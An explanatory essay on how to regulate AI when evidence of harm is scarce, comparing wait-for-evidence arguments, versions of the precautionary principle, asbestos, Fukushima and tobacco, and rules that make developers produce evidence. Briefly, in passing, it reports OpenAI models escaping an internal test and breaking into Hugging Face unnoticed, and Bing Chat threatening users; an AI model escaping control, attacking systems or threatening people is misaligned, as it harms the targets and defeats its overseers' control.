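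A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million disaster ten thousand times too likely. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and the usual scoring rules penalise the second forecaster very little for those. With the common logarithmic score, the average gap is around 0.0001 per forecast. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so it would take about a hundred million to tell which forecaster was better.

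This is a strong argument against treating a figure such as 3% as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is small. One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They answer the general problem by placing the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, who must justify their estimates. They hold that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a principle of political legitimacy, and someone could reject it while accepting everything they say about forecasting. Their argument also concerns extinction, and it has much less force against estimates of fraud or cyberattacks, for which there are past cases.

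### Resilience as the alternative

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero but research might settle the question. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, in the same category. The comparison is imperfect because some of the most informative observations of advanced AI will come from building it, whereas measuring an asteroid does not bring it closer.

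Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage whatever its source. They would strengthen computer security, screen orders for dangerous biological materials and give defenders access to powerful models. They also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, because these measures would be useful even if their view of AI is wrong. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licensing requirements for building powerful models and bans on open-weight ones.

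Resilience is attractive mainly because it doesn't require agreement on a probability. But somebody has to pay for it and carry it out. A hospital with poor computer security gains nothing from a defence programme that Congress has not funded. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government's record on resilience has been underwhelming.

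### Four reasons for holding back

Arguments from speculative harm have no natural limit. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Either figure could justify drastic measures, and nobody can show which is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. In 2026 they added that advocates of restriction should say where they would stop, because otherwise their demands will grow with each new model. This is a good reason to refuse open-ended powers, but it counts for less against a law with defined duties and scope. Demands for evidence can also be limitless. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued in 2024 that people who want evidence first should name the findings that would make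 them act, and pointed out that ideally nobody will ever have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe.

Early rules may also become entrenched. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can freeze categories that soon stop making sense. For example, a law that treats all AI in insurance as high-risk covers both software that rejects claims and software that only reads scanned forms. Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence behind the computing thresholds that US and EU policy used to select models. Court rulings and executive action did eventually reverse US restrictions on encryption software, but Narayanan and Kapoor trace part of the lasting growth of FBI surveillance to terrorism after the invention of dynamite. Delay can also let a technology become entrenched, as Collingridge's example of the motor car shows, and an expiry date can limit entrenchment more easily for rules than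 for technologies.

The third reason to wait is that people lose benefits when AI is restricted. Lofgren cited one example, Meta's decision not to release advanced models in Europe. A better example came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. This was meant to prevent attacks but hindered a victim, although one case doesn't show how many attacks the restriction prevented.

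Supporters of waiting do not always hold benefits to the standard they set for harms. Casado writes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" and mentions cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors, without giving figures or explaining the comparisons. Neither example is mainly about language models, and both cars and diagnostic software face their own safety regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor are more even-handed, writing that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to restrictions. Those losses therefore cannot settle the argument either.

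Finally, rules may favour large firms, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. In *The Evidence Gap*, published by a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that a patchwork of state laws would especially hurt startups. They also say that judges almost never have the data to weigh such laws' costs and benefits, so the size of this burden is uncertain. SB 1047 would have placed duties directly on developers of the most expensive models and on companies that provide the computing power to train them. Lofgren worried that it would hurt small companies indirectly, by leading large ones to stop releasing the open models that small companies depend on. Large firms do not always want regulation. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Who gains from a rule depends on its details, and exempting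 small developers removes only the rule's direct costs to them.

### Positions since 2025

The main advocates of waiting have refined their position more than abandoned it. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, a16z still supports enforcing existing law and adding new laws only where it falls short, and only if they are evidence-based and define marginal risks clearly. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that precaution is sometimes warranted, though it needs a stronger justification when alternatives exist. They also thought voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they expected open-weight models to catch up within months, so they wanted governments to use that time to build resilience.

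The Hugging Face break-in two months later was hard to reconcile with their 2025 claim that a dangerously literal-minded system would fail in less critical settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The OpenAI models were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice for days. The attack also arguably meets Casado's demanding definition of marginal risk, because no person directed it. However, it was not a catastrophe, and Hugging Face used open models in its defence, which supports the case for resilience.

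Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of backing a bill to let the government shut down models (The New York Sun, *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, 2026). In September he said that existing cyber laws were probably sufficient (Bolt, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*, 2026). They may not be, since US computer-crime law mostly punishes people who gain access intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that self-serving hype about the incident was leading regulators towards the wrong fixes.

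No prominent advocate of waiting appears to have publicly changed sides because of the break-in. The US government had already moved away from waiting before it happened. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor could still describe the American approach as regulating only after known harms or market failures, but by July 2026 the administration was setting conditions on what models could do before companies released them.

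## The case for acting before harm is proved

The conditions the US administration set in 2026 were precautionary, meant to prevent attacks that had not yet happened. Defenders of such measures usually begin with harms that leave no record to study until it is too late. *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), an essay from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compares advanced AI to Mount St Helens. Geologists expected the volcano to erupt after more than a century of quiet, although the group says they had no statistics on reawakening volcanoes.

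The comparison supports the argument less than it seems to, because geologists could do without statistics only by understanding volcanoes fairly well. They had studied the deposits from the mountain's earlier eruptions, and in the spring of 1980 they watched its north side bulge. Nobody understands advanced AI that well, so people who want to act early need a principle that also covers cases where theory is weak. The usual candidate is the precautionary principle, but its versions differ widely in what they require.

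### The Rio and Wingspread versions

The most widely quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a summit in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment may not put off "cost-effective measures" merely because the science is not fully certain.

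This rules out only one argument for delay. A government may still decline to act because the damage would be minor, or because the measure would cost too much for what it achieves. A health ministry applying the same rule to the symptom chatbot could not reject a line of text with the emergency number merely because no trial had shown that the chatbot keeps people at home. Requiring the chatbot to refuse symptom questions would be harder to justify. To call that requirement cost-effective, the ministry would need some estimate, which it lacks, of how many people it would help and how many would lose useful advice.

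The Rio version would not have settled the dispute over SB 1047 either. Lofgren did not demand full certainty, but she saw little evidence of any kind that models help people create weapons, and Principle 15 doesn't set a minimum amount of evidence for a threat to count.

A stronger version came from a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the organisers' account, lists 32 participants, including scientists, lawyers and environmental activists. They agreed that people should take precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Their version does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measure to be cost-effective. It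 also shifts the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity. The organisers wanted those responsible for an activity to vouch for its harmlessness and to answer for any damage.

Under this version, the chatbot's developer would have to show that the chatbot does not keep people from urgent care. The proponent only has to meet some set threshold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, which rejects critics' frequent assumption that the proof must be absolutely certain. But the Wingspread participants did not set a threshold, and the developer's burden depends heavily on it. If doctors only had to grade the chatbot's replies to a thousand written cases, the developer might finish in weeks. If the ministry wanted a trial that could detect an increase of 0.4 percentage points, the developer would need about 60,000 people with urgent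 symptoms, and would probably have replaced the model before the results arrived. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, found that the statement also does not settle who pays for precaution, what counts as a threat, or how much precaution is too much.

A company that can sell its product until somebody else proves harm may prefer not to look for it. Reversing the burden, so that the company must show safety, gives it a reason to collect information wherever the threshold is set. The EU relied on the same incentive when it required companies to provide data before they could sell chemicals.

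### A version limited to ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a narrower version of the principle. They reserve it for "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as human extinction. Where ruin is possible, they would require whoever proposes the activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For everything else they recommend ordinary risk management, weighing possible harms against benefits.

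Taleb and colleagues start from the point that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. Suppose each release of some technology carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin. The total chance is about 1% after a hundred releases and 63% after ten thousand, and it approaches certainty if the releases continue and the risk of each stays the same. A society that accepts one such gamble because the risk is small has the same reason to accept the next. They also treat ruin as infinitely bad because it is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Nobody can learn from experience how to avoid ruin, because the first clear evidence of it would be the ruin itself.

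Advocates of precaution argue that doubt about forecasts strengthens their case, because the less anyone knows, the harder it is to rule out the worst outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the same doubt weakens it. Both sides agree that the forecasts are poor, but they disagree about who should have to yield while the risk is uncertain.

Taleb and colleagues call a risk systemic if the harm could spread globally, which they think analysts can establish without calculating a probability. They leave nuclear power, at least in small quantities, to ordinary risk management, because researchers have studied its dangers extensively and an accident does local damage. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because the crops enter much of the food supply and can cross with wild plants, after which no one can separate the two.

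The symptom chatbot would fall outside this version because, although it might harm thousands of people, each case is separate and the company can withdraw the product. An open-weight model comes closer to qualifying because nobody can recall it, but its release is still not ruin if the worst result is more fraud. A language model would qualify only if it could plausibly cause global and permanent harm, for example by helping someone engineer a pandemic or by escaping human control. The route by which crops might spread harm was at least familiar biology, but a large part of the dispute about frontier models is over whether such a route exists.

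Treating ruin as infinitely bad also raises the problem of Pascal's wager, because even a tiny chance of ruin would then outweigh every other consideration. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. No new technology has such a record, so very few could be exempted on these grounds. Their own example, genetically modified crops, shows how much depends on the initial judgment that a technology carries a risk of ruin. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that existing genetically modified crops were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues hold that the absence of harm so far is no argument against a risk of ruin. That is logically correct, but it means that almost no experience with the crops could count as evidence of their safety.

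### Prohibition until scientists agree: the Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a reversed burden of proof in AI (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. According to the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the initial signatories included Bengio and Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's former national security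 adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

Prohibition is the starting point, so nobody would have to show that superintelligence is harmful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Drug law also puts the burden of proof on the maker, but it has a written standard, an agency that applies it and an accepted kind of trial. The statement does not specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists or how broad it must be. The second condition is not about evidence, so the prohibition could continue even if every scientist were satisfied. In the institute's own poll, 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which suggests that many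 Americans would accept the first condition.

The prohibition in the statement would not apply to the symptom chatbot, and Hardin describes support for controllable AI tools in health and energy. It is harder to decide where a prohibition on development should begin. A company that keeps improving a general-purpose model may not know in advance which version will exceed human ability. Regulators would need a test for when to stop development well before that version, and the signatories have not proposed one.

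The evidence for safety would also be hard to obtain. A drug company can test a new compound on a few volunteers before it treats thousands of patients. If the first failure of a superintelligent system could be irreversible, there may be no equivalent small trial, and scientists would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems. Supporters of the statement can reply that if nobody can show the system is safe, nobody should build it. Opponents can object that safety might never be proved, much as critics of evidence-gated policy object that proof of catastrophe would come too late to use.

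### Sunstein's objection

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, considers the weak versions sensible, including the one in the Rio Declaration. He takes the strong principle to require regulation of any possible danger to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this principle gives no guidance because regulation creates possible risks too, so it rules out both regulating and doing nothing.

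Some risks of regulation come from lost benefits. Strict testing protects patients from dangerous drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who might die without them. Others come from whatever replaces the regulated product. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When a US appeals court overturned most of the ban on asbestos in 1991, it pointed out that many substitutes were also known to cause cancer.

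Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they attend to only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, notice dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to trust nature more than technology. The principle seems to recommend a definite course only because its users have already decided which danger to look at. He would match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify further research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls.

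The objection is sound against the principle as he defines it, but it is less clear whether anyone holds that principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most formulations concern severe dangers rather than every possible risk, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The Wingspread Statement is more vulnerable to the objection than most formulations because it covers any threat of harm, though it also requires people to examine all the alternatives, including no action.

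### How Gardiner and Steel answer it

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. His version uses a rule called maximin, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule that would be absurdly timid. Gardiner therefore requires four conditions, which the encyclopedia takes from his paper:

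- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic threats.

The first condition is the easiest to meet for superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor have in effect argued that it holds. Extinction is certainly unacceptable. People disagree about the remaining conditions. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases cares a great deal about the gains, and someone who considers loss of control science fiction will deny that the threat is realistic. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, which a prohibition in one country would not do if another country went ahead.

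In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When they hold, many other decision rules recommend the same thing, so Gardiner's argument gives little help once a precaution is costly or uncertain to work. Steel proposes an adjustable principle instead, in which the user specifies the harm, how much must be known about it and what precaution to take. Under this principle, uncertainty must not become a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. The precaution must also be proportional, which Steel defines by two tests. Under "consistency", the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under "efficiency", less costly precautions should be preferred among those that pass the first test.

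Suppose the ministry starts with a version that forbids anything that could plausibly keep people with urgent symptoms from seeking care. This version would forbid the chatbot. It would also forbid a ban on the chatbot, because a ban could plausibly send users to a worse chatbot that also keeps them at home. The ban therefore fails the consistency test. The emergency number probably passes, since it is hard to see how it would keep anyone from a doctor. The ministry could instead require stronger evidence, such as one sound trial showing harm. If a trial then found that the chatbot kept people at home, and no trial had found that the ban did, the ban would pass. The emergency number would still be preferable on grounds of efficiency if it made the chatbot safe enough.

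This answers Sunstein because it holds the remedy to the same standard as the danger. One weakness is that researchers usually study a suspected hazard before they study the rule against it. If the ministry demands a trial, the side effects of its own ban may not count simply because nobody has looked for them.

A prohibition on superintelligence would have to pass the same test. Supporters who justify it on the grounds that superintelligence could plausibly end humanity must also consider whether the prohibition could plausibly do so, perhaps because a less careful government would keep developing superintelligence in secret. They might answer that inspections could prevent this. The two sides could then argue about whether inspections would work, which is a more definite question than how probable extinction is.

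Steel's test also requires knowing which harms are comparable. He argues that climate change could be catastrophic because many millions of people might suffer severe harm, but that an effective carbon tax, which would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, would not be. Neil Manson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replied that Steel never explains what makes a health or economic disaster a catastrophe, or how to compare the two. Manson also worried that the same harms would be counted two or three times, because Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists judge evidence, which decision rules governments adopt and what regulators decide.

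### Asbestos, a century of warnings

Steel also argues from history. According to Manson's summary, lack of precaution has done severe damage in many cases, while excessive precaution has prevented or delayed a useful technology in relatively few. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected many such cases in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Its chapter on asbestos covers a hundred years.

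Industry used asbestos, a heat-resistant fibrous mineral, in insulation, cement and brakes. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust injured workers. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles. In 1906 the London doctor Montague Murray told an official inquiry about an asbestos worker who had died with scarred lungs. The worker had told Murray that he was the last survivor of ten who had worked in the same room. That year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among workers at a factory in Normandy. The British inquiry did not add asbestos disease to the conditions that qualified for compensation, and nobody followed the workers to count how many died.

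The British government finally ordered a study in the late 1920s. It found lung scarring in about a quarter of the workers examined, and rules to control dust followed in 1931. The rules covered asbestos factories but not the many people who later cut or fitted asbestos, and officials enforced them poorly. In 1955 Richard Doll, Hill's collaborator on smoking, found that men who had worked for at least twenty years in dusty parts of one factory had about ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Some of their patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999.

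The agency's chapter estimated that 250,000 to 400,000 people in western Europe would die from asbestos over the following 35 years. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The chapter also cited a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030.

The evidence at each of these dates justified different measures. In 1898 it was enough to justify ventilation and counting deaths among workers, both of which cost little compared with the danger. A ban would have been much harder to defend then, because asbestos also protected people from fire and doctors did not begin to report lung cancer in asbestos workers until the 1930s. Failing to count deaths may have been the worst early mistake, because it kept the evidence weak for another two decades. Mesothelioma usually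 appears decades after exposure, so by the time deaths proved the danger, many more people had already inhaled the fibres. Some suspected harms from language models, such as effects on how children learn, could also be slow to appear, but bad advice about chest pain can kill someone within hours.

### False alarms and the cost of caution

The asbestos case cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be right. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards that were understood well enough to judge the outcome, and in nearly all of them governments acted too late. Its editors invited industry representatives to propose cases of needless precaution, but found none they considered suitable. This selection makes early warnings look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out most false alarms.

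The 2013 volume tried to correct for this. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that others had called false alarms, gathered from published writing and interviews with experts on regulation. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the 1976 US mass vaccination campaign against swine flu, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, fears that irradiated food would harm consumers, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. The swine flu epidemic never came, and the vaccine was linked to a rare paralysing illness.

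This is good evidence that critics of precaution had used the label "false alarm" carelessly. It does not mean that the other 84 dangers were real, because in some cases the science was still unsettled and in others no government had ever regulated the supposed risk. Four out of 88 is also not an error rate for precaution, which would require a sample of all precautionary measures, including those that nobody criticised. Tickner was not neutral, as he had taken part in the Wingspread conference.

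The count also leaves out failures of precaution in which the danger is real but the measure against it does more harm. Hansen and Tickner classify these as trade-offs between risks, not false alarms. Japan's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 may be an example. The country took its other reactors out of service, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies replaced them with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

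The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects of Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Electricity prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. In 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, the economists attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. That was more than they attributed to the accident itself, where nearly all the deaths came from the stress of evacuation and not from radiation.

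The study is observational, and fuel prices were also rising for other reasons, so the figure depends on how well the economists separated the effect of the closures from those other causes. A government should compare the deaths in cold homes with the deaths from any further accident that the closures prevented, although nobody can observe the latter. The comparison with Fukushima is less useful, because closing the other reactors could not save anybody from an accident that had already happened. The government might also have kept the reactors closed and subsidised heating, which would have avoided some of the deaths at a cost to taxpayers.

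The versions of the principle would have led to different conclusions. Wingspread would have required the operators to show that their reactors were safe before restarting them. Rio would have required the government to consider whether closing every reactor was cost-effective, a calculation that should include the effects of cold homes. Under Taleb and colleagues' version, ordinary risk management would have applied to a limited number of reactors from the start.

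Deaths like these are easy to miss because death certificates don't list the price of electricity as a cause, and it took a statistical study to find them. A rule that made chatbots refuse medical questions could cause similar deaths. Someone who would have learned from a chatbot that their chest pain was urgent might not seek help in time, and their family would have no reason to file an incident report about advice the chatbot never gave.

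## The case for rules that produce evidence

People disagree about whether to wait for studies or act early when evidence is scarce, but Casper and colleagues point out that a government can also produce more evidence. They argue that the available evidence is biased, mostly in ways that hide harm, and that waiting leaves the causes of the bias in place. A government that knows little about AI may therefore have grounds to postpone limits on what developers build, but its ignorance is a reason to require developers to test and document their models and report what goes wrong.

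### How evidence about AI becomes biased

Developers choose what to publish about their models. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant built on a language model, and it sometimes threatened users. The threats were empty, and Microsoft soon fixed the problem. But the company never published an account of the decisions that had caused the problem, so other developers and regulators learned little from the episode.

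Companies can also mislead without falsifying anything, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains. For example, they can publish only the favourable results. Suppose a company privately tests a safety feature that does nothing, and each test has a 2.5% chance of a falsely favourable result. After twenty tests, the company has about a 40% chance of at least one such result. If it publishes only that test, readers cannot know about the other nineteen.

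Another way is to apply different standards to benefits and harms. Researchers at Meta accepted a 10% significance level when they measured Facebook's benefits to well-being. In a study of the 2020 US election, Meta and its academic partners were stricter and corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The significance figure was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so they reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, but even the corrected figure would have met the 10% level that Meta used for benefits.

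Some harms are hard to measure no matter who does the research. Testers can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, but they have more trouble detecting the subtler associations that models still make after developers have trained them not to be offensive. Casper and colleagues also cite a review that found that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mostly measured general ability. A more capable model could therefore get a better safety score without being safer.

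A harm that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine in a row.

The choice of research topics also depends on who the researchers are and who pays them. Western studies of fairness in AI tend to focus on race and gender and can miss caste, which matters more in India. In 100 influential machine-learning papers, Abeba Birhane and colleagues found far more appeals to performance than to users' rights or ethical principles. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

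Waiting corrects some of these biases. Outside researchers have longer to study a released model, and slow harms eventually appear in hospital or school records. But waiting doesn't make a company release its internal tests, and researchers' access to data can get worse. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the social media company X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

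### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

Cigarette makers exploited such weaknesses for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how Doll, Hill and others linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the danger, but one executive stated that "doubt is our product", and the companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty and research bodies that would call for more studies.

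The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later the government began to require a warning on cigarette packs, but after lobbying by tobacco companies it was only a one-line statement that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies also fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packs, and weak federal rules overrode stronger state ones. By 1998, lawsuits had exposed much of what the companies knew. That year the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

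A duty to disclose internal research might have exposed the tobacco companies' deception much earlier. But the public evidence was already strong by 1964, and the government still required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. Better evidence would not have been enough to overcome the lobbying. Similarly, a disclosure law for language models can stop companies from using the excuse that nobody knows about the harms, but it cannot make legislators act on the evidence.

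Casper and colleagues extend the comparison by printing three unattributed quotations and asking readers to guess the sources. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, Lofgren's letter on SB 1047, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change. They are similar, but this proves little, because anyone who honestly thought the evidence was weak would write in much the same way. The evidence on smoking was strong in 1965, but the evidence that models helped people create weapons was not strong in 2024. *The California Report* is more careful and expressly does not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

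Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Drug regulation is a counterexample, because drug makers have to supply the proof.

### Who pays for research and advocacy

Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 statement by Bommasani and colleagues had business ties that the statement did not disclose. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded companies such as World Labs and Databricks, which future regulation might affect. In October 2024 the group added a note that several members had unlisted affiliations, but did not name those affiliations.

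The complaint about disclosure is fair, since a policymaker might have read the statement differently if the ties had been visible, but it doesn't show that the statement was wrong. Many of the same researchers listed their company ties at the end of an article they published in *Science* in July 2025.

Funding from people who worry about AI could bias evidence in the other direction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how a company can influence a field by funding researchers who sincerely hold views that suit it. Those researchers publish more, win promotion, and later edit journals and review papers. A foundation concerned about catastrophe could have the same effect by funding people who expect one. Publicity may add to the bias, because a team that finds frightening behaviour in a model is more likely to have something to announce than a team that finds nothing.

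The same people also move between funders, companies and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written by thirteen people, defends California's approach to AI regulation. By the time it appeared, two of the writers had moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that pays for much of the research on AI risk. A third had gone to Anthropic and a fourth to the state agency that administers SB 53, while one of the report's advisers had joined OpenAI. The report lists all these moves. Company money does not always favour waiting either. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

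Unlike an AI company, a foundation has no user data or unreleased models to withhold from researchers, though it can choose which questions they study. In medicine, researchers have found that company-funded studies report better results for the companies' products than studies with other funding do. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison between industry-funded and philanthropically funded research on AI risk. Until somebody does, it is sensible to require disclosure from both and give more weight to results that researchers with different funders have reproduced.

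### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues define a substantive rule as one that limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and a process rule as one that limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. For the symptom chatbot, an order to refuse medical questions would be a substantive rule, and a duty to report cases where users were harmed would be a process rule.

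They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. If a government wrongly makes a company register a model, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a government that wrongly leaves a model unregistered may not learn that a dangerous system exists. This also answers part of Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. Size and cost are poor guides to how dangerous a model is, but relying on them does less damage when they determine only who must file a report.

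The argument depends on process rules being cheap, but some are expensive. A requirement to run a trial with 60,000 urgently ill people before release would be a process rule, and it would keep most chatbots off the market. Adding a line with the emergency number is arguably a substantive change, because it alters what the chatbot tells people, but it costs almost nothing. Rules are better judged by whether the information they produce could change a decision and is worth the cost of collecting than by whether they are classed as process or substantive.

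Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives, which fall into five groups by function:

| Function | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Give governments their own expertise | Public institutes that study risks and evaluate models |
| Show which models exist and what goes into them | Registration of models; basic facts and intended uses; records of computing power |
| Look for danger in advance | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; documented security measures; documented shutdown procedures |
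| Find out what happens in use | Monitoring after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Keep the documents honest and usable | Access for regulators and, in redacted form, the public; comparison of developers' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers |

Most of these rules require companies to write down things they otherwise have a reason to leave unwritten. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a design fault in an email, because a plaintiff's lawyer may one day show it to a jury. If the law requires the document, a company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing. If courts can also compare the document with what rival developers wrote, a careless assessment becomes a legal risk.

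By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a public institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts make the comparison.

Rules that produce evidence work best against selective disclosure. They help much less with harms that are hard to measure, since a company can only document what somebody has found out. They also cannot produce a record of a disaster that has never happened, although reports of near misses might give some warning.

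### Evidence beyond observed harm

The 2025 article in *Science* came much closer to this position than the 2024 statement did. The researchers still wanted policy to focus on marginal risk, but they wrote that policymakers "should not remain idle" while evidence is limited. They recommended testing before release, monitoring after it, and more public disclosure. They also acknowledged that others had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and gave tobacco as one example.

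Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* after he vetoed SB 1047, and it came out a month before the *Science* article. It proposes much the same programme under the motto "trust but verify", which means using developers' expertise but letting outsiders check their claims. Eight people worked on both documents, which makes the agreement between them less impressive. It is more significant that several of the eight had signed the 2024 statement.

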